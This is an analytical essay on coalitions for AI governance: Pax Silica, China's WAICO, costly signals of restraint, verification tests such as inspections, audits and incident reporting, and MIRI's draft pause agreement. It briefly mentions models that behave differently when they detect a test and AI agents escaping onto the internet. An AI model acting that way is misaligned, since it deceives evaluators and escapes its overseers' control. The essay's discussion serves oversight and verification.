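Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, calls it a "coalition of capabilities". Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration’s Pax Silica agreement* (2026) explains that membership depends on a country's companies and industrial strengths. The members fit that description. Kazakhstan has minerals, Panama has the canal, and the Emirates have Mubadala, a state investor that may put money into a Pax Silica fund. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and the European Commission joined at about the same time as Kazakhstan and Panama.

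The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, mentions neither democracy nor human rights. It calls trustworthy AI systems essential to security but has no provision for testing members' models or admitting inspectors. Its closest thing to a standard for partners is a commitment to "fair market practices". In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the initiative as the best available way to protect American technological leadership. He acknowledges complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico.

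One of Pax Silica's texts may even discourage governments that favour restraint from signing. In June 2026, 35 governments signed a joint statement on AI opportunity. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, and *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) quotes Helberg telling reporters that there is "no ceiling to technology". A government that never meant to regulate AI can sign such a statement without contradicting its plans, while one that planned strict rules cannot. A useful signal of restraint would be easier for the second government to send. The effect is probably small, because the statement is not binding and the European Commission joined Pax Silica without giving up the EU's AI Act.

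In November 2026 ten of the members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. The table sorts them by V-Dem class at the end of 2025.

| V-Dem class | Signatories of the San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Australia, Japan, South Korea |
| Electoral democracy | Israel, United Kingdom, United States |
| Electoral autocracy | India, Singapore |
| Closed autocracy | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |

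Six of the world's 87 democracies signed, as did four of its 92 autocracies. Democracies were therefore about 1.6 times as likely as autocracies to be in this inner group, but with only ten signatories, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes what they agreed. They will use a common framework to identify technologies whose theft could give a hostile actor a military or economic advantage, along with the ports, power grids and data networks that AI supply chains need. They also plan five working groups:

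- policies that favour innovation;
- the adoption of AI across the economy;
- cooperation on supply chains;
- safe harbours and security hubs for those supply chains;
- the security and resilience of AI.

Protecting chips and models from theft is a safety precaution, since a stolen model can end up with someone who removes its safeguards. It also protects the owner's lead, so a government that intended to race would want it just as much. None of the five groups is responsible for deciding when a member should hold a model back.

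### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

China founded a rival body in July 2026, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese technical standards, lists 29 founding members and eight that joined soon afterwards. Any state may apply. WAICO promises to share AI skills and technology with developing countries and to respect national sovereignty.

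Most of the 37 members are autocracies, but Brazil, Kenya and South Africa are electoral democracies. Cohen and Fontaine had named all three as later candidates for their club of techno-democracies. Indonesia, another of the "swing states" that Feldstein worried about in 2020, has also joined. Joining requires almost nothing of a state, so membership is weak evidence of what it intends to do with AI.

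In August, Reuters saw a draft letter in which the US State Department told the 35 signatories of the June statement to pick sides. Department officials wrote that Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" (AsiaOne, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, 2026). They did not name China, but an American official said the aim was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". Reuters could not determine when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first.

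Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups, and it still belonged to both in late October. RUSI explains that Kazakhstan needs technology from both powers. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first was late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. It plans a $10 billion data centre site with 100,000 more advanced chips, while Chinese companies supply parts of several other layers of its AI industry.

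Meeting the letter's condition is a costly signal for a state in this position, because it has to give up WAICO for Pax Silica. If Kazakhstan left WAICO, Washington would learn that the Kazakh government valued Pax Silica more. But that preference depends on chips, minerals and relations with a powerful neighbour. A Kazakh government that planned to test every model carefully would weigh the two memberships in much the same way as one that planned to test none, and would make the same choice. Washington would therefore learn little about Kazakhstan's restraint from the choice, since its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

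Leaving WAICO is weak evidence of loyalty, because a government that cared only about getting chips would also leave, and might return to China if Chinese chips improved. Washington would learn nothing from most other coalition members' compliance. Japan and Australia had not joined WAICO and had little reason to, so they could meet the condition of staying out without giving anything up.

So far, the United States has used Pax Silica to promote AI, so partners that align with Washington are aligning with promotion rather than restraint. Alignment would be a sign of restraint if Washington were itself restrained and could get its partners to follow. A loyal Kazakhstan, for example, would then adopt American safety rules as well as buy American chips.

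An ultimatum also affects states outside the group, as Kydd found with NATO. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the San Francisco signatories of politicising supply chains and cites the foreign ministry's objection to "ideological lines" and exclusive blocs. The signatories range from Japan to Qatar, so the charge of ideology is weak, but the charge of exclusivity is fair. A Chinese official could reasonably infer from the draft letter that the United States would treat China no differently if it behaved better.

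### Who buys AI from whom

Trade in AI does not divide the world neatly into two political camps either. In *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Unver and Ertan (2022) found that China and the United States each export AI to both democracies and autocracies, and that China exports to more countries. They used three datasets, from Stanford University, the Carnegie Endowment and the World Bank, to test the common view that autocracies import AI from China and democracies import it from the United States.

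Unexpectedly, regime type helped to explain where American exports went but not where Chinese exports went. American exports also went mainly to wealthy countries, and a buyer's military spending and income per head were among the strongest predictors. This fits with Pax Silica including Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, although the study predates that coalition by almost four years.

Unver and Ertan also found that more countries imported surveillance and policing AI from the United States than from China, while Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese facial recognition. These results can both be right, because a count of importing countries gives a single contract the same weight as a nationwide system and leaves out what the buyer did with the product. A coalition that judged applicants by their suppliers would learn a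 little about repression from purchases of facial recognition during unrest, but hardly anything from AI imports as a whole.

### Tests of conduct

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner made an early attempt to work out which acts would reveal more in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They distinguish four ways in which a signal about AI can be costly:

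- Tied hands: a leader makes a public promise and pays a political price for breaking it.
- Sunk costs: a government pays at the start and cannot get the money back, as when it builds facilities for testing AI.
- Instalment costs: a government keeps paying, for example by accounting for the chips in its data centres year after year.
- Reducible costs: a government pays at the start but can recover some of the cost later, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

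Instalment costs are the most useful signals for a coalition because they keep producing evidence after a state has joined and its government has changed. Sunk costs mainly show that a state is rich. Tied-hands signals depend on audience costs, for which the evidence is weak.

The table compares five entry tests that bear on restraint itself.

| Test | Cost to a restrained state | Cost to an unrestrained state | Easiest way to fake it | Can outsiders check it today? |
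|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting inspections | Exposure of some secrets | The same, plus the risk of discovery | Move the work to an undeclared site | Buildings and chips, yes; software, mostly no |
| Disclosing large computing clusters | Small | Small, unless limits follow | Spread the chips over many small sites | Largely, for the biggest sites |
| Independent audits before release | Fees and a short delay | Part of its lead | Pick a lenient auditor or submit a weaker model | Often for open-weight models; otherwise only with access |
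| Incident reporting | Some embarrassment | More embarrassment, if it reports honestly | Say nothing | Only when someone else notices the incident |
| Binding limits on military or domestic use | Little, unless it fears a rival | Weapons or tools of control that it wants | Pass a law and ignore it | Domestic use, partly; military use, hardly |

### Inspections and computing clusters

An inspection costs every state something, because inspectors may learn commercial or military secrets. Call this cost s. An unrestrained state also runs a chance d that inspectors will discover what it is doing, and then suffers a penalty P. If membership is worth B, the test separates the two kinds of state when

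s < B < s + dP.

Suppose s is 2, P is 20 and B is 6. Inspectors then need more than a 20% chance of finding a violation to keep unrestrained states out. If their chance is only 10%, an unrestrained state expects to lose 4 and gain 6, so it joins. If the coalition offers chips and models worth 10, the required chance rises to 40%. If inspections put secrets worth more than B at risk, restrained states would stay out too. American drug companies worried about their secrets in this way when the biological weapons protocol was under negotiation in 2001.

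The test depends on what inspectors can find, which for now is mostly hardware. Disclosing large clusters helps by giving inspectors a list to start from. But disclosure alone is weak evidence of intentions, because a government that is proud of its data centres will announce them anyway. Kazakhstan has published the location of its planned site, the number of chips and the name of the developer.

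A state that wanted to hide a cluster could split it up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that nobody may keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. It would also prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use half of that, so 16 chips would take

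10²⁴ / (16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about four years, to reach the limit. One small cluster is therefore no threat. But a hundred of them, working together without loss of speed, would need only two weeks. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, they would cost $50 million, which almost any government could afford. Linking distant clusters does slow training down, but a ban on large sites would still need a way to count chips as well as buildings.

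Counting chips is more practical because few companies make advanced AI chips. The Pax Silica coalition is starting a digital system in Panama to speed up ports and customs, and Bean suggests that its real-time data could also help enforce export controls on AI chips. An inspectorate could use the same kind of records to trace shipments.

American export licences already work somewhat like a conduct test, because Washington can refuse the next shipment to a buyer that breaks the conditions. Washington can use the conditions on chips for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to check whether the chips stayed where they should, which is some evidence of whether the buyers keep agreements. It learns much less about their safety precautions, since a company can account for every chip and still train a dangerous model on them.

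### Audits and incident reports

An audit before release is a good test of whether a government is restrained or racing, because a restrained government gives up little more than the fee, while a racing one also loses valuable time. If the racing government's companies are three months ahead of their rivals, a month-long audit uses up a third of their lead.

The easiest way for a developer to avoid a compulsory audit is not to release the model. It can still use a powerful system inside its own laboratory or give it to the armed forces. An auditor can also be too friendly to the developer, or be shown a weaker version than customers get. Even an honest developer may mislead the auditor unknowingly, because some models behave differently when they detect a test.

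Outsiders can test open-weight models without permission, as CAISI has done with DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models, so they could easily expose a false audit. To test a closed model, they depend on the developer and its government for access. The UK's AI Security Institute lost such access in June 2026, even though the UK belonged to Pax Silica.

A coalition that only counts incident reports can misjudge which states are safer. A careful state might have ten serious incidents in a year and report them all, while a careless one has twenty and reports two. Judged by the number of reports, the careless state would look five times as safe. If the coalition then penalised members for each report, it would encourage the careful state to underreport as well.

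A better measure is the share of independently discovered incidents that the state had itself reported. If foreign companies and researchers discovered five of the careful state's incidents, they would find all five in its reports, but if they discovered ten of the careless state's twenty, they might find only one. This measure works for cyberattacks and for AI agents that escape onto the internet, because the victims are often abroad. It doesn't work for accidents inside a laboratory, which are likely to provide the earliest warnings about loss of control. To learn about those, the coalition would need whistleblowers, who are safer in some countries than in others.

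### Limits on military and domestic use

A binding limit on using AI for repression would seriously constrain a government that relied on it and barely affect one that did not. In principle, that makes it the best of the five tests for distinguishing states by intention, but it only covers intentions about repression. A state that passed could still neglect safety. A government can also easily pass a law it doesn't follow, as China's constitutional promise of freedom of speech shows, so a coalition would have to look at court cases, police purchases and the treatment of critics. Some of this evidence is available even for closed autocracies. Beraja and colleagues, for example, used Chinese procurement records.

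The coalition's founders would also have to pass the test, but the United States does not yet meet the standard Amodei proposes.

Military limits are much harder to check. The same drone can wait for a human to approve each strike or choose its own targets, and the difference may be a software update that nobody outside the unit sees. Even a restrained state may be at a disadvantage if it gives up autonomous weapons and its neighbour does not, so how much it loses by accepting a limit depends on the neighbour as much as on its own intentions. Estonia and Poland did not endorse the A Coruña principles on military AI, but few people would conclude that they are reckless. A partner would learn more from a limit that applied to both sides of a border than from one that applied only to coalition members.

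No single test here is as good as the hypothetical one with a likelihood ratio of 9. Two tests with a ratio of 3 each would match it if they failed independently, because the ratios would multiply. They probably would not, since a government that can hide a cluster can usually hide an accident too, so the second test would add less than a factor of 3. Pairing tests that are faked in different ways would help. For example, if a coalition checked for both hidden clusters and dangerous models, a cheating government would need secrecy to conceal a cluster and a compliant auditor to pass a dangerous model.

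### An agreement between rivals

A coalition can also make cheating unattractive to every state instead of trying to judge each state's intentions. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, drafted an agreement of this kind in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts with the United States and China, which have little reason to trust each other, and sets no condition on regime type.

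The two governments would be the first members of an executive council, and other states would join over time. The draft would work in steps:

1. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies find existing AI chips, using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.
2. Owners move all but the smallest groups of chips into monitored facilities, and the coalition tracks new chips from the factory.
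3. The coalition bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². Smaller runs are free.
4. Inspectors stay at the facilities to check what the chips are doing, until engineers can build tamper-resistant monitors into the chips themselves.
5. Governments prohibit research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the monitoring easier to evade.

Each of the two powers would also keep its own means of checking on the other, so neither would have to rely on an international inspectorate. States that stayed outside would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition would, if necessary, disrupt their attempts to build superintelligence.

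The case for beginning with China is that a coalition of democracies without it could not deliver a pause in AI development, however restrained its members were. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, another country would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years.

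MIRI's researchers admit that their plan has serious drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and the system would create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course creates more. The political will for the plan does not exist. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but produced no joint statement. Later that year, the two presidents promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but without inspections.

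The limit on training would also weaken with time. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the proposed maximum. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, an approved run could have matched R1 by about April 2026. The draft therefore restricts research too, and this part needs the most trust because two people can improve a training method without a data centre. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to catch them. These would probably work better in the United States than in China, so Washington might think it was accepting more effective inspections than Beijing was.

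The racing game of Roussel and colleagues gives an idea of how good the inspections would have to be. With W (the winner's advantage) and C (the cost of losing control) both at 1, a state that honours a pause expects 0.50, and one that secretly races while its rival pauses expects 0.57. If the rival finds out early enough to race as well, the cheat expects only 0.28. With a chance d of such a discovery, cheating is worth

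0.57 − 0.29d,

which falls below 0.50 once d is above about 0.24. Two selfish states could therefore keep a pause going if each had a one in four chance of catching the other in time, even with no penalty except a resumed race.

The required chance of detection rises steeply with the fear of losing. If W were 2, meaning that the loser lost as much as the winner gained, the required chance would be about 72%. An American government that expects a Chinese victory to end its freedom needs far better verification than one that merely dislikes the idea, and so do Chinese leaders who think an American victory would remove them from power. Intelligence agencies may well have a better than 72% chance of spotting a huge new data centre, but even a 24% chance of spotting a small team working on algorithms looks optimistic.
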